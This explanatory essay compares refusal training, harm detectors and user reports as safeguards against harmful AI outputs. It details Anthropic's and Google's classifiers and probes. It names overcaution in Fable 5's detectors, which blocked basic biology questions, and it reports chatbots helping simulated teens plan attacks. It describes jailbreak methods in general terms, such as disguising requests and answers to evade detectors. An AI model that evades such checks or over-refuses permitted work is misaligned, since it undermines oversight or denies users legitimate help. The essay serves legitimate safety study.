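# Proactive and reactive safeguards against harmful AI outputs

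## Three ways to stop a harmful output

AI systems that write text or make images sometimes produce harmful material, such as fraudulent emails or directions for building a weapon. A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a system from producing or spreading such material. Developers can train the model to refuse harmful requests. They can also run a detector, a separate program or model that scores requests and outputs for harm, and block or remove whatever scores too high. Or they can wait for a user report and act on it. Despite the name, the complaint may come from an onlooker or the person harmed as well as from the user.

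Large developers use all of these safeguards at once. OpenAI (2025), in an update on its voluntary commitments for the Paris AI summit, listed refusals, usage monitoring and enforcement among its measures for deployed models. The disagreement is over which safeguard to rely on most, and the answer depends partly on when each one acts.

### One request, step by step

When a user asks a chatbot how to make a chemical weapon, the outcome depends largely on training completed before the request. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says the company trains ChatGPT to refuse requests for instructions, tactics or planning that could meaningfully enable violence. It also says ChatGPT is trained to keep discussing violence for historical, educational or preventive reasons, leaving out operational detail where necessary, so a refusal can be partial. If the training works in the chemical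 weapon case, the model declines and produces no recipe.

A detector (the technical term is usually "classifier") can act on a request before the model starts to answer. Google's guidance for developers distinguishes input classifiers, which filter requests, from output classifiers, which catch harmful answers that the model produced anyway. When a detector flags something as possibly harmful, the exchange can still continue. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) explains that if a user seems to want spam or malware, the system can steer the answer by adding to the model's instructions. The company stops the model from responding at all only in a narrow set of cases. With Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, a flagged biology request goes to a less capable model instead.

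If the request gets through, the model starts to answer, and most chatbots display the text as it is generated, which is a problem for a detector built to read complete answers. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) describes the developer's two options. The developer can hold back the answer until the check is finished, which makes the user wait, or show it immediately and accept an "exposure window" in which the user may read harmful text before the detector has scored it. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers both, as described in its *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* (2026). By default, the service holds each chunk of text until it has scanned it. In the other mode, it sends chunks to the user immediately, so the user may see inappropriate content before the scan detects it and the service blocks the rest.

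Researchers have designed detectors for unfinished text to stop harmful answers sooner. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, call a check on the finished answer full detection and a check midway partial detection. They built a dataset of 29,000 request-and-answer pairs with harm labels on individual words, and used it to train a monitor that follows the answer as the model writes. After seeing on average the first 18% of an answer, the monitor scored above 0.95 on macro F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms. That is about as good as full detection, but a user watching the screen could already have read that much of the answer.

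StreamGuard, a detector by Kavumba and colleagues, is meant to act earlier still. It estimates how harmful the likely continuations of an unfinished answer would be, even if the answer contains nothing harmful yet. To train it, they had four language models each write four continuations of every partial answer, scored all sixteen with an existing detector and used the average as the target. On 813 harmful answers, the largest version caught 92.6% on time and 2.5% late, and missed 4.9%. "On time" means by the end of the sentence that human or machine labels mark as the start of the harm, so on a service that shows text immediately, the user may already have seen that sentence.

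A detector can also check the request and the answer together, because some answers look harmless without the question. Anthropic replaced its separate input and output detectors with one that reads the whole exchange, and then added a first check that needs less computing power. This check is an activation probe, a small detector that reads the main model's internal states instead of its text. It screens all traffic and passes on only what looks suspicious. If the probe flags a harmless exchange, the stronger detector can still clear the answer, so the mistake only wastes some computing time, but a harmful exchange that the probe misses never reaches the stronger detector.

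If every check fails and the user gets the recipe, the remaining safeguard is a report. The person who asked for the recipe is unlikely to send one, but if he posts it on a forum, a reader may complain to the developer, whose staff can then investigate the account. Staff also review conversations flagged by automated systems. At OpenAI, trained reviewers read a flagged conversation in context and decide whether to dismiss the flag, ban the account or escalate the case, and the company notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to others. By then someone has already read the output, so detection that leads only to a later review can be nearly as slow as a report.

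### What "remove" can mean

Removing AI output can mean different actions that protect different people, whereas removing something from a social platform usually means taking down a post. A developer that withholds an answer before it is displayed keeps it from everyone, including the person who asked.

Deleting a harmful output from a conversation is a weaker safeguard. Fortune (2025) reported that when the app of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, was asked about the historical significance of Tiananmen Square, it began typing out information about the 1989 massacre, then replaced the answer with an apology. Anyone reading along had already seen the beginning and could have copied it.

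A developer can remove a published image from its own pages, but it must rely on other websites to remove their copies. Suspending an account makes further harmful outputs harder to get, but doesn't affect the output that prompted the suspension. This works only if the person doesn't return under another name, so OpenAI also bans a user's other accounts and tries to detect new ones, though users can appeal.

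### Where "proactive" and "reactive" come from

The vocabulary of proactive and reactive safeguards comes from the study of content moderation, the work of deciding which user posts may stay on a website. In *The Virtues of Moderation*, a law article on how online communities govern themselves, Grimmelmann (2015) distinguished moderators who act ex ante, allowing some actions and preventing others, from those who act ex post, punishing offenders and putting right what has gone wrong. He argued that acting beforehand applies the same rules to everything, while acting afterwards saves effort because moderators look only where they are needed. He also noted that checking first delays everything, and that unwanted material can do damage if it stays up too long.

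*The New Governors* (Klonick, 2018), a study of how Facebook, YouTube and Twitter policed speech, built on that scheme and added a second distinction. Moderation is reactive when moderators assess content only after others bring it to their attention, and proactive when they look for it themselves. This distinction is separate from timing, since a platform can search for material on its own initiative and still find it only after publication. Klonick gives the example of terrorist content, which dedicated teams at Facebook had been seeking out since early 2016. Moderators reviewed almost everything else that users published only if another user flagged it. Facebook's users flagged more than a million items a day, the vast majority of which broke no rule.

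The two approaches also worked together. Copyright holders reported videos on YouTube, and the reported material eventually went into a database that the company's software used to check later uploads. Platforms have since moved further towards automation, and part of Bloch-Wehba's *Automation in Moderation* is titled "From Reactive to Proactive".

Users make the material that a platform hosts, but a chatbot's developer runs the system that makes its outputs. The developer can therefore influence what the system produces, through training, and can check an output before the user sees it. Reports are less useful for chatbots, however, because the flags Klonick describes came from a post's audience, and an answer in a private chat often has only one reader, who may have wanted exactly that answer.

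Some older tools also work poorly on AI outputs. Platforms find known images of child sexual abuse with PhotoDNA, software that reduces a picture to a numerical signature and compares it with a list of signatures from illegal images. Klonick put that list at around 720,000 images. Anthropic runs a check of this kind on pictures that users upload. A newly generated picture isn't on any list, so a developer has to judge it by what it shows.

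Refusals do not fit the old division between "proactive" and "reactive". A refusal is preventive, or ex ante in Grimmelmann's terms, but it does not involve anyone looking for harmful outputs. The model responds as it was trained to, and no separate system scores the result. Li and colleagues similarly treat refusal training as a guardrail inside the model and a detector as an external one, and they point out that when the internal guardrail fails, the harmful text goes straight to the user. A refusal by itself also produces no flag that would lead a reviewer to the account. If "proactive" simply meant "before the harm", refusals and detectors would count as one policy, and a developer could claim to be proactive without ever checking an output. There are therefore three options, and "proactive detection" here means only that the developer looks for harmful outputs itself, without waiting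 for a complaint, and blocks or removes them.

### Clearly harmful and disputed material

The appeal of each option depends on what it is meant to stop. Some output is clearly harmful, meaning that nearly everyone would judge it illegal or seriously dangerous. Examples include sexual images of children and working instructions for a weapon that could kill large numbers of people. There is little reason to allow such output, so the debate is mostly about how to catch it.

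Other material is disputed, either because people disagree about whether it is harmful or because the harm depends on who is asking. The DeepSeek answer about Tiananmen is disputed for the first reason, since the Chinese authorities suppress the subject while most other countries treat it as ordinary history. The same mechanism that withdraws a weapon recipe can also withdraw the Tiananmen answer.

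Advanced virology questions are dual-use, meaning that the answers can be used for good or ill, with no sharp line between the two. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) points out that scientists who make live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to prevent. It sorts biology requests into four groups: clearly harmful, dual-use, very likely harmless but blocked as a safety margin, and clearly harmless. At launch, Anthropic set the margin so wide that Fable 5's detectors blocked almost all biology requests. The newsletter Understanding AI, in *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, reported that the question "What is protein?" was enough to send a user to a weaker model. The detectors caught this undisputedly harmless question because Anthropic had chosen a wide margin around the disputed ones.

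### Four numbers that describe a detector

Every detector misses some harmful outputs and flags some harmless ones, and describing these errors takes four numbers. The table shows results for a hypothetical detector on 1,000 outputs, 20 of them harmful.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Harmless | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 68 | 932 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all traffic that is harmful, here 20 in 1,000 items, or 2%. Recall is the share of harmful items that the detector flags, here 19 of 20, or 95%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags, here 49 of 980, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, here 19 of 68, or about 28%. So most of the detector's flags are wrong, even though it classifies 95% of harmful items and 95% of harmless items correctly.

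The base rate causes that. If half of the 1,000 outputs were harmful, the same detector would flag 475 of them along with 25 harmless ones, and its precision would be 95%. If only one output in 1,000 were harmful, precision would fall to about 2%. Harmful items often make up a large share of test collections but presumably a much smaller share of ordinary traffic, so precision on a test is a poor predictor of precision in use.

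The invented rates are close to real ones. StreamGuard wrongly flagged 4.5% of harmless answers on a test whose harmless items were designed to resemble harmful ones. The rate can be much lower on ordinary traffic. Anthropic measured refusals on 0.05% of harmless queries during a month of use. If the detector in the table matched that rate with its recall unchanged, it would wrongly flag about one in every 2,000 outputs, and its precision would be about 97%.

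Developers can trade missed harm for false alarms, or the reverse, by changing the score at which the detector flags an item. Li and colleagues' monitor cuts an answer off once it finds a set number of harmful words. Lowering that number catches more harm but also interrupts more innocent answers.

All of these figures depend on someone having correctly sorted the items into harmful and harmless, and there may be no agreed way to sort disputed material. Kavumba and colleagues report results for strict and loose versions of an existing detector, Qwen3Guard. On one collection of requests, the loose version scored 80.1 and the strict one 75.3 (F1 again, but out of 100). On another, the strict version scored 85.7 and the loose one 75.5. They attribute such differences to a probable mismatch of policies, with the people who labelled the collections drawing the line in different places. Figures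 for clearly harmful material are therefore more trustworthy than figures for "harm" in general.

### The three positions

Most developers use all three safeguards but differ over which to rely on most. For biology in Fable 5, Anthropic relied mainly on detectors, because the alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months while it refined the detectors. Those who favor proactive detection argue that models will sometimes fail to refuse and that complaints come too late or never, so the developer has to look for harmful outputs itself. Those who favor refusals argue that it is best to stop a harmful output in the model, before there is anything to find or remove. Those who favor reports argue that a developer should step in when someone reports an actual harm and otherwise leave its users' conversations alone.

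## The case for detecting and removing harmful outputs

AI developers can check each answer before anyone sees it. Supporters of proactive detection argue that a company that can block instructions for making a weapon at that point has no good reason to wait for a complaint.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate's petition *AI Platforms Must Stop Harming People* opposes chatbots that produce self-harm content or help users plan school shootings. The group writes that the "safeguards to stop this already exist" and accuses many AI companies of "choosing speed and profit over safety". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive also holds developers responsible, writing that whether someone can misuse an AI system to build a biological weapon "depends on what safeguards its developers put in place" and on how they test them (Amodei, 2026).

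A model that refused every harmful request would need no detector. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a Google DeepMind paper, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) considered relying on refusals but decided against it because current training methods do not make models robust enough.

Supporters also argue that a detector is easier to repair than a model. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, warn that training the main model to do its own safety checks could make it worse at other tasks and harder to patch later. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, had earlier trained a model on successful attacks and found that the training didn't reliably carry over to new settings, for example from ordinary text to computer code.

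Claude Fable 5 shows how fast a developer can change a detector. Anthropic launched the model on June 9, 2026, and a technique for getting past its safeguards then prompted US export controls. By July 1, Fable 5 had returned with a new detector that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). In August, the company loosened its detectors and cut the model's biology blocks by about 85%, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026).

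### From a written policy to a block

Anthropic has published an unusually detailed account of how it builds a detector. The process starts with a written policy, which Sharma and colleagues call a constitution, that lists in plain language what the detector should block and what it should allow. The chemical weapons policy, for example, lists purifying restricted chemicals as blocked and explaining high-school chemistry as allowed. The researchers found that listing what is allowed was essential for limiting over-refusal, which means blocking requests that the rules allow.

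Next, Sharma and colleagues turned the policy into training examples. They had a language model without safety training write requests covering both lists, along with harmful and harmless answers. They then translated and paraphrased these examples, rewrote some in the style of known attacks, and had a model invent new attacks. They also added harmless material from outside contractors, so they did not need their users' conversations for this.

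When the policy changes, the developer edits the lists, generates new examples and retrains the detector. The main model stays as it was.

The detector is itself a language model, retrained to identify harmful text. The first version of Constitutional Classifiers used two of them, one for requests and one for answers.

The answer detector produces a new score after every token, which is a word or part of a word. Suppose a finished answer has T tokens, and let y be 1 if the whole answer is harmful and 0 if it is not. After each token t, the detector estimates

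p(y = 1 | tokens 1 to t),

which is the probability that the finished answer will be harmful, given the text so far. Training adds up the errors in this estimate over all T positions. As training went on, the researchers gradually replaced the estimate at each position with the highest estimate up to that point. This matches how the detector works in use, where one high score is enough to end the answer.

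The last design choice is the threshold, the score above which the service blocks. Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds for their two detectors and kept the pair that caught the most attacks without exceeding set limits on false alarms. For instance, false alarms could rise by at most half a percentage point on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot exchanges.

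A threshold also reflects a judgement about which mistakes are worse. For a detector of cyberattack requests, Kramár and colleagues gave a false alarm on an ordinary request ten times the weight of a missed attack, because real attacks are very rare. They gave a false alarm on a harmless question about computer security less weight than a missed attack.

### The first Constitutional Classifiers

Constitutional Classifiers defend against jailbreaks, which are prompting techniques that get past a model's safeguards. They mainly target the universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on nearly every question in a field. A jailbreak that works on one question in five is of limited use to someone without training who wants to make a chemical weapon, because they need detailed and correct answers to a long series of questions and usually can't tell when an answer is wrong.

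Sharma and colleagues illustrated this with a simple model of a weapon project as a series of steps. They gave the attacker a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step, based on their most successful tester. In a ten-step project, the chance of a detailed answer at every step would be 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6%. However, the model treats the steps as independent. An attack that works on one question may well work on the next, and a universal jailbreak is the extreme case.

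To look for one, Anthropic ran a red-teaming exercise, in which people attack a system to find its weak points. It invited 405 people and offered up to $15,000 for a successful report. Participants had to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it scored at least half as high for detail as the answers of a model without safeguards. About 183 people took an active part, spending an estimated total of 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417).

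None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions. When the researchers counted only answers as detailed as the unguarded model's, no participant got more than six, even across several reports. One report had seemed to succeed completely, but only because a software error let through up to 128 tokens after the detector had flagged the answer. Even with a good detector, harmful text can reach the user if the service is slow to stop it.

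This prototype was far too strict for ordinary use, refusing about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The researchers built a more practical version, with a policy covering only chemical weapons, and tested it on automated attacks. Anthropic reports that adding the detectors reduced the attacks' success rate from 86% with refusal training alone to 4.4%.

The practical version raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. It also increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%.

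The benefit differs for attacks written by people. In a sample of prompts from the red-teaming exercise, 14% succeeded against refusal training alone. Adding a request detector cut that to 2%, and adding an answer detector as well cut it to 0.5%. The starting figure is low partly because the testers had often changed their requests to get past the detectors. Even a model with no safety training gave an answer harmful enough to count for only about 16% of these prompts. So the fall from 86% to 4.4% applies to one set of attacks, and the rate could differ for another.

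The narrow policy also seems to have reduced false alarms. When the researchers applied the improved method to all four kinds of weapons, the false positive rate on real traffic was about 1.74%. They had reported no universal jailbreak, but Anthropic later acknowledged in its summary of the first generation that a bug bounty participant had found one.

### The 2026 successor

Further testing showed that attackers could get past the two detectors by disguising a request or its answer so that neither looked harmful by itself. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore tried a single detector that checked the request and answer together. This worked better but used about 50% more computing power, because a larger model now processed the answers.

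A two-stage system needed less than a fifth of the computing of the single detector. A small detector screened all traffic and passed about 10% of it to a larger one. Much of the saving, however, came from building the second stage on a newer model.

An activation probe made the first stage cheaper still. As a language model processes a token, it produces long lists of numbers called activations, which it uses to choose the next token. A simple probe gives each of these numbers a weight and turns the total into a probability of harm:

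p = σ(w·x + b).

Here x is the list of activations, w the list of weights and b a constant, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Training determines w and b. The main model has to compute x anyway, so the probe adds only a little arithmetic. The researchers estimate that a probe on Google's open-weight model Gemma 3 27B would need about 377,000 operations per token. A separate detector the size of the smaller Gemma 3 4B would need about 8 billion, more than 20,000 times as many.

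Two changes to training made the probe more accurate. The researchers averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that a single unusual word could not trigger it.

They also changed how training counts errors at the start of an answer. A harmful answer and a harmless one may begin with the same words, and ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% on that opening. The researchers gave more weight to the places where the probe's harm scores are highest. The probe could then score a harmless opening as harmless, without a penalty if the answer turned harmful later.

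On roughly 7,000 exchanges from human red-teaming, the best probe missed about 1.4% of attacks. A separate detector built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, missed slightly fewer and flagged fewer harmless scientific requests. The probe and the detector made somewhat different mistakes, so combining their scores worked better than using either alone.

An earlier paper by Cunningham and colleagues on detectors that need little computation supports the same conclusion. They found that a probe could match a separate detector 2% the size of the main model, and that putting a lightweight method first in a two-stage system cut computation more than tenfold with little loss of accuracy. However, they did not let attackers work against these detectors directly.

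In the production system, the probe sends about 5.5% of exchanges to a second detector built from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system then combines the raw scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × second detector.

Anthropic had people attack each version, this time with eight questions about weapons. An attack counted as "high-risk" if it got more than five answers with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's. The table shows the results, with computing power measured relative to the older design, which had separate detectors for requests and answers.

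| System | Attack attempts | High-risk attacks found | Per 1,000 attempts | Refusals on real traffic | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer detectors | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One detector for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages, no probe | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Two stages with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

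Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours of testing. Anthropic estimates that the system adds roughly 1% to the computing required for Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the first generation.

The fall in cost is the clearest result. The evidence on attacks is weaker because very few succeeded. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about four high-risk attacks instead of one, so luck may explain part of the difference. The versions also guarded different models, and the bounty's questions and payments changed over time. Expert testers outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system that lacked a probe, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

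Anthropic describes the fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop, but its newer build of the older design had already reached 0.073%. Most of the improvement therefore came before the change of design. The final system also refuses slightly more real traffic than the two versions before it.

### Google's probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind has built similar detectors for cyberattack requests. Kramár and colleagues say these requests are hard to detect because attackers and defenders ask for much the same things. A request to find weaknesses in a program could come from a criminal or from the person whose job is to fix them. The researchers apply their probes only to requests, and they name detectors for answers as future work.

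The main difficulty was detecting a short harmful request inside a long prompt, since Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens. The researchers trained probes on short prompts and tested them on attacks inside very long ones. A probe that averaged its scores over the whole prompt missed 99% of the attacks, and a more elaborate type that gave some tokens more weight than others missed 88%.

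The researchers solved the problem by scoring ten-token stretches and using the highest score. The probe they selected missed 3% of the long attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2% of long harmless prompts. Training on long prompts also worked but cost 22 times as much.

The probe missed 8.6% of short attacks, the same share as Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model that the researchers had instructed to act as a detector. The probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. The researchers got the best results by having the probe decide the clear cases in either direction and Flash judge the remaining 8% or so. This combination cost about a fiftieth as much as Flash alone and made fewer errors, although the uncertainty ranges overlap.

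Google has used these findings to deploy probes in the public versions of Gemini. The researchers acknowledge that their methods do little against attackers who adapt to the detector.

These detectors are cheap enough that cost is no longer a strong reason for a large developer to leave traffic unchecked. But the tests cover only weapons and cyberattacks. The Center for Countering Digital Hate is also worried about self-harm content and deepfakes, and results on chemical weapons don't show that detectors for those harms would work as well.

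### Releases that depend on detectors

Anthropic now relies on detectors when deciding who may use its strongest models. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products built on the same model. Fable is open to everyone because it has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organizations with a beneficial use in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

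The arrangement began in June, when the company released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5 handed requests about biology to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) also lists certain requests about cybersecurity, chemistry and distillation, which means using one model's answers to train another. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the safeguards were triggered in under 5% of sessions on average.

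In its safety assessment of the June models, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. On tests of skills such as writing code to exploit a security flaw, Mythos 5 scored far above Opus 4.8. Fable 5 scored about the same as Opus 4.8 because its detectors recognised the tasks and sent them to Opus 4.8. This suggests that the detectors work on undisguised requests, but attackers would try to hide what they were doing.

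In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 concluded that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. The company still released Fable 5.1 to the public, with the same biology safeguards as Fable 5. It widened the safety margin for cybersecurity because the new model was more capable.

Refusals alone would make this kind of release harder. If a developer trains a model to refuse questions about dangerous viruses, the model refuses vaccine researchers too. A detector is separate from the model, so the developer can relax it for people it has vetted and keep it on for the public. Without detectors, the developer might have to withhold the model from the public or train a second version. This is probably the strongest commercial argument for detection, and it gives the developer an incentive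 to believe that its detectors are good enough.

In November, Anthropic decided that its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", according to Amodei, quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). He said the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the classifiers. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company also delayed the training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment.

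The pause is evidence that at least one developer will give up revenue when its detectors fall short. It also counts against the Center's claim that the necessary safeguards already exist, at least for the most capable models.

### Objections

Critics reply that a detector adds little if it fails on the same requests as the model it guards. They also object to false alarms, which in Fable 5's case extended to basic biology. Some object on privacy grounds, because proactive detection means a company's software checks everyone's conversations, including the great majority that contain nothing harmful. Others worry about who writes the policy, since detectors can also suppress political speech, as with DeepSeek's answer about Tiananmen. And a developer's detectors cannot protect an open-weight model, because people who run it on their own computers can leave the detectors out.

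## The case for relying on the model's own refusals

A refusal comes from the model itself, so this safeguard is present wherever the model runs, including on computers where nobody runs a detector. People who favor relying on refusals also argue that if the model never writes a weapon recipe, nobody has to find it, block it or take it down, and the user can't read it before that happens.

Refusals also help protect privacy, because a model can decline a request without anyone storing the conversation as suspicious or reading it later. A detector that blocks an answer immediately doesn't require this either, so the advantage is mainly over systems where developers have added human review.

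Supporters also say that a model can use context. The same question about an overdose may come from a nursing student or from someone who has spent the last ten minutes describing despair. Newer detectors also read the whole exchange, so the model's advantage over them is that it can change its answer, by leaving out the dangerous detail or giving the number of a crisis line.

OpenAI makes a version of this case in *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, a post about training GPT-5. Even there, the model's training is one of several layers, alongside checks on requests and content filters.

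### How a model learns to refuse

A language model first learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents, which does little to teach it to decline requests. Developers train it to refuse afterwards, usually in two steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers, including polite refusals. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, each of which receives a score, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

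The scores can come from human raters, who compare pairs of answers. The developer then trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer a rater would prefer. Collecting these ratings takes a lot of work, so Anthropic's Constitutional AI method replaces some of it with critiques written by a model. OpenAI's Rule-Based Rewards method splits a safety policy into clauses and uses them to give more detailed feedback.

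A model trained only on scores has to infer the rules from examples. OpenAI's o1 and o3 models learned them more directly, through a method called deliberative alignment. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the method. Engineers attach the written policy to a request, tell a model to consult it, and record the model's reasoning and answer. Another model judges the answers and discards the examples with unsafe ones. The engineers then delete the policy from the requests and train a new model on what remains, so that it learns to recall the policy and reason about it unprompted. They then train the new model further with reinforcement learning.

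### From judging requests to judging answers

Before GPT-5, OpenAI mostly taught its models to either comply in full or refuse, depending on what the user seemed to want. Yuan and colleagues illustrate the weakness of this approach with two requests for the same technical details about setting off fireworks material from a distance. o3 fully answered the one that reads like an engineering exercise but refused the other, which sounds slightly more suspicious.

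This sorting works worst for dual-use subjects such as virology. If the model can only comply or refuse, policy writers have to choose between turning away scientists and giving details to attackers.

With safe completions, the training judges the answer instead. The model learns to give a full answer when the request is harmless. When the subject is restricted, it gives general guidance without working details. If even that would be unsafe, it refuses, briefly explains why and suggests something safer. During reinforcement learning, one reward model scores the answer's safety, s, and another scores its helpfulness, h. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and the reward is

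r = h × s.

The training reward is a response's helpfulness score, h, multiplied by its safety score, s. Suppose a user asks for bomb instructions (the scores here are invented). A complete recipe is helpful to that user but severely unsafe, so h = 1, s = 0 and the reward is 0. A bare "I can't help with that" is safe but nearly useless, so h = 0.1, s = 1 and the reward is 0.1. A refusal that explains the danger and offers safe alternatives might reach h = 0.6 with s = 1, for a reward of 0.6. If the training added the two scores instead, the complete recipe would earn 1, almost as much as the bare refusal's 1.1.

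OpenAI rewrote its policy on illicit behavior to match. The test is now whether the answer would make harm materially easier, rather than whether the user is seeking advice or instructions for wrongdoing. The model can now answer a question about how car thieves work with a broad overview of well-known methods. But if the request shows harmful intent, such as a user saying he wants to blow up a building, the model should refuse to give even general information that the policy would otherwise allow.

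### OpenAI's comparison with refusal training

Yuan and colleagues tested the new method on two pairs of models. For a controlled experiment, they trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, changing only the type of safety training. They also compared two released models, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many other ways. The controlled pair is therefore better evidence about the method.

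The evaluation used about 9,000 prompts on safety-related subjects from ChatGPT traffic, and a language model graded four answers to each against OpenAI's policies. GPT-5 Thinking gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 points on malicious ones. In the controlled comparison, safe completions improved safety on dual-use prompts and left it about the same on other prompts, except for a small decline on malicious prompts about illicit activity.

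In that pair, safe answers to malicious prompts also became more helpful, by over one point on a scale from 1 to 4. Part of that gain comes from the scale, on which a bare refusal scores lowest by definition.

The researchers then had people compare answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior, with three to five reviewers for each comparison. The reviewers judged safety for themselves, without seeing OpenAI's policy.

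| | Refusal training | Safe completions |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair: answers rated safe | 87% | 90% |
| Controlled pair: judged more helpful | 30% | 53% |
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking: answers rated safe | 85% | 90% |
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking: judged more helpful | 32% | 56% |

In the controlled pair, helpfulness improved a lot and safety only a little. Reviewers still rated about a tenth of the new method's answers unsafe, although the prompts came from risky subjects and the rate would be much lower in ordinary traffic.

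The remaining failures were milder. On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, an automated grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. This is a point in favor of training, because when a detector misses a harmful answer, the user receives the full answer.

In October 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate concluded the opposite, that safe completions prevent unsafe outputs less well than the earlier refusals did, according to MLex's *OpenAI's latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO's research says* (2025). It gave GPT-5 and the older GPT-4o the same 120 prompts and counted 63 harmful answers from GPT-5 and 52 from GPT-4o, according to an article carried by Patient Safety Learning. Futurism reported that GPT-4o refused to write a fictional suicide note, while GPT-5 wrote one.

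Both results could be right. The Center used a different older model, and a gap of 11 answers in 120 may be partly due to chance. The subjects also differed. More than half of OpenAI's prompts concerned illicit activity, while the Center's examples involve suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. A general overview of weapons gives an attacker little help, but a general list of self-harm methods could be dangerous to a distressed teenager. Leaving out the working details may therefore be a good rule for weapons but not for self-harm.

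*ALTSTEER* (2026) proposes steering a model to offer explanations and constructive alternatives when it refuses, without changing which requests it refuses.

### Outside tests of chatbots

Campaign and child-safety groups test finished products, which makes their results harder to interpret. A chatbot's reply depends on the model's training, hidden instructions, detectors and the settings for the user's age. A harmful answer means that the model failed to refuse and any detectors failed to stop it, but a safe answer could be due to either the model or a detector. These tests can therefore reveal failed refusals without measuring how well refusals would work alone.

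For *Killer Apps*, published in March 2026, the Center and CNN tested ten popular chatbots. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that in November and December 2025, researchers posing as 13-year-old boys worked through 18 scenarios, including school shootings, political assassinations and synagogue bombings. They used accounts in the US and Ireland and collected more than 700 responses, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests*.

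ASIS International reported that eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their responses. Perplexity helped in 100% and Meta AI in 97%. Only Anthropic's Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused more than half the time, and only Claude consistently discouraged the user, doing so in 76% of responses.

According to eWeek's *AI Chatbots Help Teens Plan Violence, Study Reveals*, the chatbots' replies often became more dangerous as researchers moved the conversation gradually from grievances and emotional distress towards planning violence. This casts some doubt on the claim that models weigh context, since the earlier messages should have made the later ones more alarming.

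Companies mostly said their products had changed since the test. Meta said it had added a fix, Microsoft said new safety features had improved Copilot's responses, and Google and OpenAI said they had introduced new models, according to The Verge Today's *Ai chatbots investigation help teens plan violence*. Character.AI pointed to its disclaimers and said conversations with its characters are fictional.

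The Center for Countering Digital Hate cites this research in its petition, which says the necessary safeguards already exist. The results support that claim for requests like these, because chatbots given the same scenarios ranged from complying nearly every time to refusing most of the time. Much of the failure therefore seems to come from developers' choices. But 18 scenarios are a narrow sample, and even the best performer was far from perfect.

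The Center also tested ChatGPT's model outside the app for *Fake Friend* in 2025, sending it prompts about mental health, eating disorders and substance abuse through OpenAI's interface for software developers. CommBox's *Fake friend* reports 638 harmful responses out of 1,200, or 53%. This is closer to a test of the model because the app's parental controls were not involved.

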